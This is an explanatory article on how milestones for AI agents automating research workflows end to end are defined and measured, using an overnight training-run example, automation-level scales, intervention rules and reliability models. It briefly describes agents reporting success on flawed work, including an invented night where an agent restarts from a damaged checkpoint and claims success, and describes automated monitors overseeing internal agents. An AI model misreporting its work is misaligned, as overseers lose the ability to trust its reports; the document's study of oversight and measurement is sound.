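# When AI systems carry out routine research and monitoring work end to end: how the milestones are defined, tested and dated

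## What it means to automate a workflow from end to end

Automation is the transfer of a function from a person to a machine. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, adds that the machine must accomplish the function independently. Most automation covers single functions, such as holding an aircraft's altitude or adding up a spreadsheet column. AI companies now aim to automate whole pieces of research work, so that a software system takes an assignment and returns a finished result without a person doing any of the steps in between. Companies and forecasters give dates for reaching that goal, but whether anyone has met one depends on what counts as the work.

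A *workflow* is a series of steps that turns an assignment into a finished result. Each step uses what the previous one produced, so an early mistake carries through to later steps. *End-to-end automation* means that an AI system carries out every step, though people may set the goal and use the result.

The systems that carry out this work are *agents*, AI models (now usually large language models) that have access to software tools and can choose their own sequence of actions toward a goal. In the formal definition given by *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of automated discovery, an agent receives a goal G and a set of tools, then follows a policy (a rule for picking the next action) that yields a sequence a₀, a₁, …, a_T, after which control returns to the scientist. The definition doesn't specify how long the sequence runs or how often a person interrupts it. Both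 are aspects of autonomy, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, treats as a separate property and defines as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. Most present agents are only partly autonomous.

An *intervention* is any human correction, hint, approval or repair between the assignment and the finished result. Even a "yes" to an agent's question counts. An *unattended run* is a stretch of work without interventions.

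The usual measure of a task's size is its *human-time length*, the time a skilled person would need to do it. An agent might take ten minutes or all night to do a four-hour task.

The *autonomous success rate* is the share of assigned tasks that an agent completes correctly with no intervention. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use agents, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. The plain success rate for tasks of that length was therefore more than double the autonomous one. An agent's own message that it has finished is weak evidence that the work is correct. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, a news story about the company's later figures, mentions assignments that looked complete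 but contained mistakes that took people substantial work to correct.

### An overnight training run

During a training run, computers use large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers. A run can occupy many chips for weeks, and a fault at two in the morning that nobody notices until nine wastes seven hours of computing time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists monitoring experiments to prevent crashes and finding and fixing bugs among a research engineer's typical tasks. It assigns choosing hypotheses and allocating computing power to research scientists.

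Suppose a researcher goes home at 7 p.m. and leaves an agent in charge of a training run until morning. At 2 a.m. the loss jumps, although this measure of the model's error should gradually fall.

| Step | What happens | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Assign | The researcher picks the run, describes what a healthy one looks like and sets limits on what the agent may do | Direction |
| Watch | The agent reads the loss, the running speed and the error logs every few minutes | Execution |
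| Notice | The agent recognises the jump as a fault and not as ordinary noise | Execution |
| Diagnose | The agent traces the jump to one machine that returns corrupted numbers | Execution |
| Decide | The agent chooses to go back to the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and leave that machine out | Execution |
| Restart | The agent relaunches the run | Execution |
| Confirm | The agent checks that the loss is falling again | Execution |
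| Report | The agent writes up the night's events for the morning | Execution |
| Judge | The researcher checks the report against the logs and accepts or rejects it | Review |

A person can take part in a workflow at three points: *direction* (choosing and specifying the work), *execution* (doing its steps) and *review* (checking the result). *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, similarly separates workflow control, task execution and validation authority, and adds scientific responsibility as a fourth item. A researcher can remain responsible for an overnight run even when the agent does everything.

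One row of the table is open to dispute. Choosing a remedy for a broken machine is a technical matter. If the cause had instead been the researcher's own settings, such as a learning rate set too high, the remedy would change the experiment itself, and choosing it would be closer to direction. The agent cannot know in advance which kind of problem it will face, so the assignment has to state how far its authority goes.

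The steps also differ in difficulty. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that the company's agents had an autonomous success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. A night that includes a fault requires some of both, so neither figure gives the success rate for the whole workflow.

### Four claims that sound alike

"AI now handles our overnight monitoring" could mean any of four things.

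*AI helps with the work.* The researcher stays up to monitor the run and asks a chatbot what an error message means. A person still does every step, perhaps faster. Toner and colleagues' definition of "automated AI R&D" includes this kind of help because it covers any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. They deliberately draw no clean line between assisting researchers and replacing them. That definition suits a workshop about a general trend but is too broad for deciding whether a company has reached a milestone.

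*AI does some steps.* For example, an agent watches the training loss and wakes the researcher when it jumps, and the researcher diagnoses the fault and restarts the run. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* has a level for such systems, which complete a predefined stage of the research and then hand back control. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates "task autonomy", one bounded task, from "workflow autonomy", several tasks joined together. Despite its name, workflow autonomy falls well short of end-to-end automation, because people still select, approve and carry information from one task to the next.

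*An AI agent does every step, from monitoring to reporting, under human supervision.* At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, the agent works on its own while the researcher periodically inspects its report, shifts priorities and refines the plan. At the middle of five levels in *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open AI model, the AI manages routine workflows but needs human approval for consequential decisions.

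A workflow can be automated from end to end while a person supervises it, as long as she only reads along. The run is still unattended, because the agent does every step. If she has to approve a step, such as a restart, she has intervened and the decision is partly hers, so the workflow is not automated from end to end. A company could truthfully describe both arrangements as human oversight.

*AI does every step with nobody checking.* The agent works through the night, and in the morning the run continues on the basis of its report. The agent may do exactly what it did under supervision, but now nobody catches its errors. If it misread the fault and restarted from a damaged checkpoint, the damage stays in the model. This claim is stronger than end-to-end automation requires, since a person can check a finished report without having done any of the work behind it. *AutoResearch AI* has a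 level called "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", in which AI may run something like a whole pipeline while people still decide whether to accept the result.

None of the four claims requires an AI system to choose its own goals. *ZGCM-1* includes this only at its top level, where the AI also identifies research objectives. One level below, the AI plans, executes and iterates within objectives that people have set. The developers' ratings of their own work varied a good deal by task. Experimentation and deployment reached the fourth level, while the design of model architectures and learning algorithms was at the second and never rose above the third. These ratings are a team's judgments of its own practice, but they are a reason to distrust any single level assigned to a whole research programme.

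### Degrees of automation before AI agents

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could jointly operate remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots did not exist, and direct control from the surface was slow and clumsy, so engineers had to decide how much to hand over to the computer. They distinguished sharing control, where the person and computer work on the same task at once, from trading control, where the person gives the computer complete control of a task for a while. Intervention meant that the computer traded control back. At the press of a button, one prototype arm could take a nut off a bolt, put it in a box and return control to the operator, completing a small workflow with no human step in the middle.

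Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale became the standard way to describe the range. At the bottom, the person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests actions; then it carries out a suggestion if the person approves; then it gives the person a limited time to veto; then it acts and tells the person afterwards. At the top, it acts without regard to the person. In the two o'clock restart, an agent that needs permission leaves the chips idle until the researcher wakes up in the morning. An agent that announces "restarting in ten minutes unless you object" doesn't have to wait for the researcher, and neither does one that restarts first and mentions it in the morning report.

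A single scale can't describe a system that is highly automated for one function but not for another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can have its own degree of automation. In the overnight example, the agent might acquire information with no human involvement, analyse it with very little, need approval for its decision, and then act alone. An average of the four would not show whether the researcher's phone will ring for that approval, which is what matters to her.

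Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can impose new demands for coordination on them. The obvious example is the person left to supervise. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Sharing a task between person and machine does not always combine their strengths either. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people worked on a control task with different parts of it automated. Performance was significantly worse when person and system generated the options together than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered the operators' workload and improved their grasp of the situation, but performance rose only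 slightly. The task was very different from supervising a language-model agent, so the particular results may not carry over, but they are evidence against assuming that a little more human involvement is always a little safer.

### Why acceleration is a different quantity

Acceleration is how much faster research advances because of AI. AI can speed up research a lot while people are still involved in every workflow, and it can also run a whole workflow without people and without speeding up research much.

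Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that the steps of a project follow one another, that AI takes over a share p of the time they used to need, and that it does that share s times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Take a ten-hour job in which AI does nine hours' worth of work almost instantly and a person still needs one hour for the rest. The job goes ten times faster, and it is still not an example of end-to-end automation. Now take overnight monitoring that makes up 2% of a project's time. Even if an agent does all of it instantly and perfectly, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. (Restarting idle chips sooner may be worth a good deal more than that, but it is a separate gain.)

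OpenAI drew the same distinction in its September account. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The company expected the overall pace of research to lag behind such figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Computing power is a further limit. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) noted that OpenAI had published nothing demonstrating that research output had grown in step with the hours its agents ran.

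People can also mistake the share of tasks that AI performs for a measure of end-to-end automation. Suppose AI does 90 of the 100 steps in ten workflows of ten steps each. If each workflow keeps one human step, none runs from end to end without a person, but if all ten human steps fall in a single workflow, the other nine do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on what AI companies should disclose, raises this objection to company-wide averages and recommends that companies flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

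### The three choices in every milestone

A *milestone* is a stated level of automation that an observer can judge reached or not reached on a given date. "Automated overnight monitoring by January" does not meet this definition because it leaves three things unspecified.

Whether a workflow is automated from end to end depends on which steps count as part of it. A monitoring workflow might end when the fault is noticed, or it might also include diagnosis, restart and the report. A company that counts only noticing the fault could reach its milestone years before one that counts every step. There are many candidate tasks to consider. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, the research institute Epoch AI's first attempt to catalogue the work inside a frontier AI company, lists more than sixty in six categories.

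The researcher has to give the assignment, and somebody will presumably read the report. Between those two points, the milestone's rules on human help might forbid all contact, let the agent ask one question, or require approval for every restart.

*How reliable the system must be.* An agent that handles the faults in an overnight run once has shown that it can, but whether a researcher can go to sleep depends on how often it does so correctly. Published measures of AI ability often use a 50% or 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds that often. Even an 80% success rate would mean mishandling one fault in five. OpenAI's definition of a "research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, specifies the size of task (up to a few days of a skilled researcher's time) but no required success rate.

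## Deciding which steps count and what human help is allowed

### Where the work begins and ends

To judge whether an AI system does every step of a workflow, we first need a list of the steps. The US Department of Labor already keeps such a list for most occupations in O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each requires. Much of the research covered by *AI Impact Review*, an overview of methods for estimating how AI affects work, draws on O\*NET.

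The catalogue is too coarse for AI research. Epoch AI found fifteen tasks listed under the nearest match to a researcher at a frontier AI company, "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's earlier *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* observed that test designers had picked tasks piecemeal because they seemed relevant to AI research.

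The taxonomy that Epoch AI published in June 2026 keeps O\*NET's method of breaking a job into tasks but applies it to a single kind of employer. The researchers worked from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, and sorted more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each phase has its own inputs and outputs; the run phase, for example, might start from a benchmark with its supporting software and end with a set of results. The run phase has three parts: monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the models that serve users stable. Monitoring here means watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and returning the run to a healthy state.

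By that description, an agent that only wakes the researcher when the loss jumps does about half of the monitoring. The overnight run also includes tasks outside monitoring. Taking a broken machine out of service looks more like cluster maintenance, and the morning report belongs with communication. A company could automate everything under "monitoring runs" and still need a person for part of the night. Whoever writes the milestone therefore has to pick tasks from several phases and say how they connect.

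One useful rule, from Epoch AI, is to split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. Under this rule, "handle training faults" is too broad to count as one task, because a fixed threshold can detect a jump in the loss, but working out whether a broken machine or a bad learning rate caused it takes diagnosis. The researchers divided matters of judgement more finely, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can handle them.

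A milestone should specify where the workflow starts as carefully as where it ends. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, provides a paper's code and data and requires the model to rerun everything and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. That is a strong result for a workflow that starts with all the files provided, but the workflow is longer when a researcher first has to choose the paper and track down missing data.

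A list of human tasks can also go out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key takeaways, which AI systems might not need if they had other ways of communicating with one another. A milestone that required every step on the human list could remain unmet because of a step that is no longer needed. The milestone can avoid this by requiring only the result, which is that by morning the researcher can find out what went wrong and what the agent did about it, with or without a memo.

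### Why automating 90% of the work is not enough

If people still do 10% of a project's hours, as in the ten-hour job described earlier, the project can go at most ten times as fast. In the speed-up formula, p is the AI's share of the hours and s is its speed. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, which leaves 1 / (1 − p). Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Speed of AI on its 90% of the work | Speed-up of the whole project |
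|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times |
| Instant | 10 times |

When people still work 10% of the original hours, raising the AI's speed from 100 to 1,000 times human speed barely shortens the whole job. Halving the human share to 5% doubles the maximum overall speedup from ten times to twenty. Anthropic saw the same effect in its own software work, where human review became the constraint as its model Claude produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

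The calculation assumes that the human share stays at one tenth, but delegation can create new human work. If people spend another 10% of the original hours checking the AI's work, the limit falls from tenfold to fivefold. The human share therefore has to include checking time.

A human step can also delay the work for much longer than the step itself takes. If the 2 a.m. restart has to wait until 9 a.m. for the researcher's approval, her part takes one minute of a fourteen-hour night. The night is more than 99.8% automated when measured by labour, but it loses seven hours of computing time.

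The number of workflows with no human steps depends on how the human steps are distributed. If AI does nine steps in ten and the human steps fall at random, a ten-step workflow has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having no human steps. In practice, the human steps probably cluster in the harder workflows, which would leave more of the easy ones fully automated.

### Anthropic's six levels

Epoch AI rated each task in its taxonomy from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems automate. Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026 and labels the levels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The right-hand column shows how the levels apply to the overnight run.

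| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Overnight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of it | The researcher stays up and watches the run |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before | She asks a chatbot what an error code means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of the work and reviews everything | The AI picks out suspicious log entries while she investigates |
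| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | The agent traces the fault on request, and she chooses the remedy |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output | The agent works from fault to report, but she corrects its choice of checkpoint |
| AL5, autonomous | Completes the task from end to end | Little or nothing | She reads about the fault the next morning |

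AL4 requires the AI to work from a high-level request, so a run in which a researcher dictates each command doesn't qualify. But the AI need complete only "most" of the task, and the person may correct it along the way. An overnight run in which a researcher corrects the agent twice could therefore qualify, though it would fall short of end-to-end automation because it wasn't unattended.

The definition of AL5, the top level, is not settled. Epoch AI's wording allows "little or no human involvement", which might include one brief approval. Anthropic's version, as Raj describes it in *AI is now building AI*, is stricter and has the AI operating fully autonomously without a human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that can identify a problem, determine what work it requires, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. In monitoring, "identify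 a problem" may just mean noticing the fault, but in research it could mean choosing the question, which end-to-end automation does not require.

An agent that receives a research question from a person and does everything else unaided exceeds the description of AL4. Whether it reaches AL5, the top level, depends on which version of that level the rater applies. If a milestone is defined only as "AL5", raters could disagree about whether this agent meets it.

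### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduced measurements of how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first is an "R&D Automation Index". By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

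IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from them. It arranged the tasks into 542 nodes at different levels of detail, 378 of them the narrowest task categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

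The sample is large, averaging about forty tasks for each of the narrowest categories, and it has the advantage of starting from work the company actually did, while benchmark tasks are chosen partly because they are easy to score. The rating is the weak point, because a second Claude model may catch careless judgements by the first, but both could easily apply the same wrong definition of "leads". Human raters could grade a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's scores, and the rate of agreement would show how far to trust Claude's scores on the rest.

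Written records can also misrepresent how independently an AI worked. If a researcher fixes a setting without mentioning it on Slack, the records make the AI look more independent than it was. They can also understate its role, since an agent may do a great deal of work that nobody writes about. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the threshold lies. Well over 60% of the work was still at AL3 in August, just below the threshold. If many tasks cross from "the person makes the decisions" to "the person corrects the decisions" in the same few months, the index rises steeply even though each task has changed only a little. The jump therefore doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold. The index also doesn't measure the proportion of assignments that Claude finished without help, which is closer to what OpenAI's published intervention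 figures measure.

The index also depends on how task categories are weighted. Suppose 26% of categories have reached AL4, but they take up only 10% of researchers' hours. The index would be 26% if all categories counted equally and 10% if they were weighted by hours. Anyone who builds a milestone on such an index should fix the weights beforehand, along with a rule for tasks that appear or disappear between editions.

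Anthropic calls the index a prototype and plans to publish the measurements regularly, but no second edition seems to have appeared by early November 2026. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor figures like these. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, but the report covers how much AI speeds up the company's research and does not update the index. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, citing confidential information that could help other AI developers. Outside readers therefore have few ways to check either number.

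The word "supervises" in the definition of AL4 also needs some qualification at this scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about fifty of those reached a person. Individual researchers presumably watch their own agents, but the company-wide supervision is almost entirely automated. A block by the monitor is not a human intervention, so if a milestone is meant to show whether the agent could have worked safely without the monitor, its rules have to count blocks separately.

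### Scales based on the person's role

Epoch AI's levels combine how much the AI does with how much the person does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent. A *consultant* gives advice and states preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for an action. An *observer* can only watch the work and stop it in an emergency.

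Anthropic's AL4 could fit three of these roles. A researcher who steers the agent with advice is a consultant, one who only consents to restarts is an approver, and one who shares some of the diagnosis might still be a collaborator. The user-role scale is better for specifying what help a milestone allows, because each role corresponds to something a person may or may not do. It provides less information about the size of the job, since a person can be an observer even when the agent is only renaming files.

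Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice that is partly separate from ability. A company can assign a human approver to a capable agent because mistakes would be expensive, or assign only an observer to a poor agent because the company doesn't care about the result. An announcement that researchers have become observers describes how the company uses its agents, but a success rate is needed to show whether the arrangement works.

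The car industry's scale also depends on who takes over when something fails. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in J3016. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under specified conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures under those conditions, for instance by stopping the car safely. Level 5 removes the restriction to specified conditions. IT之家 compared Anthropic's levels to this scale, but Epoch AI's definitions don't specify who is responsible for recovering from a failure.

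That omission matters a lot for an overnight run. Two agents might each handle nineteen faults out of twenty without help. On the twentieth, one phones the researcher, so she has to keep her phone on and stay fit to work all night. The other saves the state of the run, stops it safely and leaves an explanation for the morning. Their success rates are equal, but only the second lets her sleep. The driving standard also shows how to limit the claim. A Level 4 car drives itself only on permitted roads, and the claim for an agent can similarly be limited to "training runs of this type, on this cluster, with these known kinds of fault".

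### Measuring the help that remains

A rule about human help is useful only if somebody records how much help people give. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Someone who approves a plan without understanding it satisfies a rule requiring human approval but provides hardly any oversight by this definition.

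Of the metrics that concern what people still do, the simplest in principle is researchers' time allocation, which software would track automatically across their activities. This would give an estimate of the human share in Amdahl's law, including time spent on checking. It would also show whether researchers spent the hours saved by automated monitoring on reading reports. The metric requires new tracking software and raises privacy concerns. Less time on monitoring could also mean that researchers have stopped paying attention.

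That possibility is a reason to pair it with what Chan and colleagues call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A company would look back at finished AI work, such as code or analyses, and count how much of it had defects, grouped by how closely people had reviewed it. If 2% of reviewed restart decisions later turn out to be wrong, against 12% of unreviewed ones on comparable faults, the reviewers are still doing part of the work, and a claim of autonomy based on the 2% figure would credit the agent with their corrections. Chan and colleagues rate this as the most laborious of their oversight metrics, since the company has to tag each piece of work and follow it up.

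An AI permission list, which records the actions an agent may take on its own and those that need human approval or review, is much easier to keep. For the overnight run, it might allow the agent to read logs and restart from a checkpoint but require approval to change the learning rate. This would settle the dispute over where the agent's authority ends before the fault occurs. However, the list shows only what the company permits, and an agent allowed to restart a run may never have managed to do so.

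In surveys of high-stakes decisions, staff would report how far AI took part and how closely people oversaw it after a company sets research priorities, starts a major training run or releases a model. Chan and colleagues particularly warn about AI being used more in such decisions while defects in its work also increase. General staff surveys of AI use and productivity are cheaper still, but they depend on people's impressions of their own speed.

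The most direct way to test whether human help matters is to compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same tasks. The experimenters would decide beforehand what people in the mixed teams may do, such as review results, redirect the agent, supply context or take over a subtask. If these people mostly review results and the mixed teams do better than AI alone, their review is still improving the work. The result applies only to people of similar skill to those tested, since a novice may miss a fault that an expert would spot.

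Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Fewer researchers or a larger computing share could indicate automation, but a hiring freeze or higher chip prices would produce the same changes, so these metrics are weak evidence about any particular workflow. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics in combination. They also recommend sharing the sensitive ones only with auditors or key government decision-makers.

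### Human work that goes uncounted

An intervention rule covers the time between the assignment and the finished result. People also do a lot of work before and after that, and some of it makes the agent look more independent than it is.

The first step is writing the specification. "Keep the run healthy" is a high-level request, but someone who writes a twenty-page guide to every known fault and its remedy has already done much of the diagnosis. If the guide takes fifteen hours to write and is used for 300 nights, it adds only three minutes of human work per night, which hardly matters. If it is used for one night, it saves the researcher no time compared with staying up to monitor the run. A fair account gives both the preparation time and the number of runs that used the guide.

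Tools raise a similar problem. An engineer may write a script that tests every machine, isolates the faulty one and restarts the run from the last good checkpoint. An agent that runs the script at the right moment has completed the workflow, which is what matters to the researcher. But the result is weak evidence of how the agent would cope on a cluster without the script. Evaluators can count the tool as part of the whole system, but they should state who built it when they make a claim about the model's ability.

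The measured success rate also depends on which tasks the researcher delegates. Suppose that, out of 100 training faults, the researcher gives the agent the 40 that look routine, and it handles 36 correctly. Its success rate is 90% on the delegated faults, but it has handled only 36% of all faults. If the milestone covers "training faults" in general, the denominator should include the 60 that the researcher did not delegate.

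Discarded attempts can distort the record even more. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If a person keeps a successful attempt and deletes the other four, an agent with a 50% success rate appears to succeed on about 97% of tasks. An automatic test could select the attempt instead, if it can tell good results from bad. With a live training run, there may be no second attempt, because a bad restart has already used the computing time.

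Checking the result comes last and may take the longest. Chan and colleagues expect that greater automation could shift people towards verifying that AI designed and ran experiments correctly. Time spent on such a review counts towards human hours, but the review isn't an intervention. If the reviewer finds a mistake and fixes it before anyone records the result, she has done one of the steps, regardless of her job title.

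### The same nights under three rules

The effect of the help rule is easiest to see with invented numbers. Take twenty nights, each with one training fault. The workflow runs from the assignment at 7 p.m. to an accurate report at 9 a.m., and it includes noticing the fault, diagnosing it, restarting the run and confirming that it has recovered. The three possible rules are these:

- *No intervention.* Nobody sends the agent anything between the assignment and the report.
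- *Approvals allowed.* The agent may ask for consent to its own plan, and the researcher may say yes as often as it asks. If she says no or suggests another plan, the night fails.
- *One correction allowed.* The researcher may step in once, to correct the agent or for any smaller purpose such as an approval. A second contact fails the night.

| What happened | Nights | No intervention | Approvals allowed | One correction allowed |
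|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent handled the fault correctly without any contact | 8 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent proposed the right remedy and asked twice for consent, once to drop the machine and once to restart | 6 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The agent chose a damaged checkpoint, the researcher named an earlier one, and the agent did the rest | 4 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The agent restarted from a damaged checkpoint and reported success, and nobody noticed until morning | 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
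| **Nights passed** | **20** | **8 (40%)** | **14 (70%)** | **12 (60%)** |

If a milestone requires success on more than half of the nights, the agent has reached it under rules that permit approvals or one correction, but not under rules that permit no intervention. The agent's behavior was the same in all three cases. Only eight of the twenty nights meet the definition of end-to-end automation.

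An agent's success rate can depend heavily on whether the approval rule counts a refusal as a correction. Suppose the agent's plan is right 70% of the time, the researcher always recognises a bad plan, and after a refusal the agent makes a fresh attempt with the same odds. If a refusal doesn't count against the agent, its success rate after two attempts is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. The additional 21 percentage points come from the researcher's judgement, and counting a refusal as a correction keeps them out of the agent's score.

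The six nights with two approvals are the hardest to interpret. The agent's plans were right, so it might have managed alone, but the company's permissions didn't let it try. The 40% figure therefore partly reflects company policy, while the 70% figure depends on a person being awake to approve. To find out what the agent can do unattended, the company would have to let it restart some runs without asking, perhaps starting with small ones where a mistake would do little harm.

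## Deciding how reliable the system must be

The agent succeeded on 40% to 70% of the twenty invented nights, depending on the help rule. Neither figure is enough for the researcher to decide whether to go to bed and leave the agent working. She also needs to know how much harm a bad night would do, and how quickly small chances of error add up over a long piece of work.

### How small errors add up

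If a night's monitoring takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right independently with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the night, then the chance of a successful night is p²⁰. This is 82% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 36% if each succeeds 95% of the time. For a 99% chance of a successful night, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation round to find how many steps an agent can string together before its success rate for the whole task drops to some level s:

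H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of s = 50%, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete tasks of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete tasks of about 693. The second agent can do tasks ten times as long, but it would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents break both assumptions. Errors that occur together ruin fewer nights than the same number of independent errors. Suppose an agent misunderstands the cluster's layout one night in twenty and gets every step wrong that night, but makes no mistakes on other nights. It gets 95% of steps right, and 95% of its nights are free of errors.

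Repairing errors can matter even more. If the agent catches and fixes a share r of its errors before a later step depends on them, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its errors has a lasting error rate of 1% per step, which raises its chance of finishing the 20-step overnight run without a lasting error from 36% back to 82%. Its best chance to repair errors in that run is when it checks that the loss is falling again. That check will catch a restart that failed outright, but it might miss a restart from a slightly damaged checkpoint, because the loss can fall anyway. An agent can also change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, so the damage done by repairs has to be subtracted from r.

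### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count, since one engineer's "diagnose the fault" is another's fifteen commands. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counted minutes of human working time instead. His model gives each agent a constant *hazard*, which is its chance of failing in the next minute if it hasn't failed yet. A radioactive atom decays in the same way, and the 50% time horizon, T50, becomes the agent's half-life. For a task of human-time length t,

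success = 0.5^(t / T50)

and the horizon for any other success rate p is T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5). The right-hand column applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 0.32 | 93 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 44 min |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 min |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 25 seconds |

Under the model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model also gives the delay between milestones that differ only in their required success rate. The 99% horizon has to double about six times to reach the present 50% horizon, which takes nearly four years at the seven-month doubling time that Ord used.

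Ord laid this curve over results from METR's first suite of 170 tasks and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers where his has one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 against the predicted 0.32. People did much better on long tasks than the curve predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. (Ord's paper puts the prediction at 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time task length doubles, whereas his own rule squares it.) Pooling people of different skill could produce some of that gap.

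### Claude Opus 4.5 and the limits of the model

A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, departed much further from the prediction. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes (METR, 2026), and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. The ratio is 0.09, whereas the half-life model would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. Some of the gap could be noise, because METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Both horizons also come from a single fitted curve, so an error in one affects the other.

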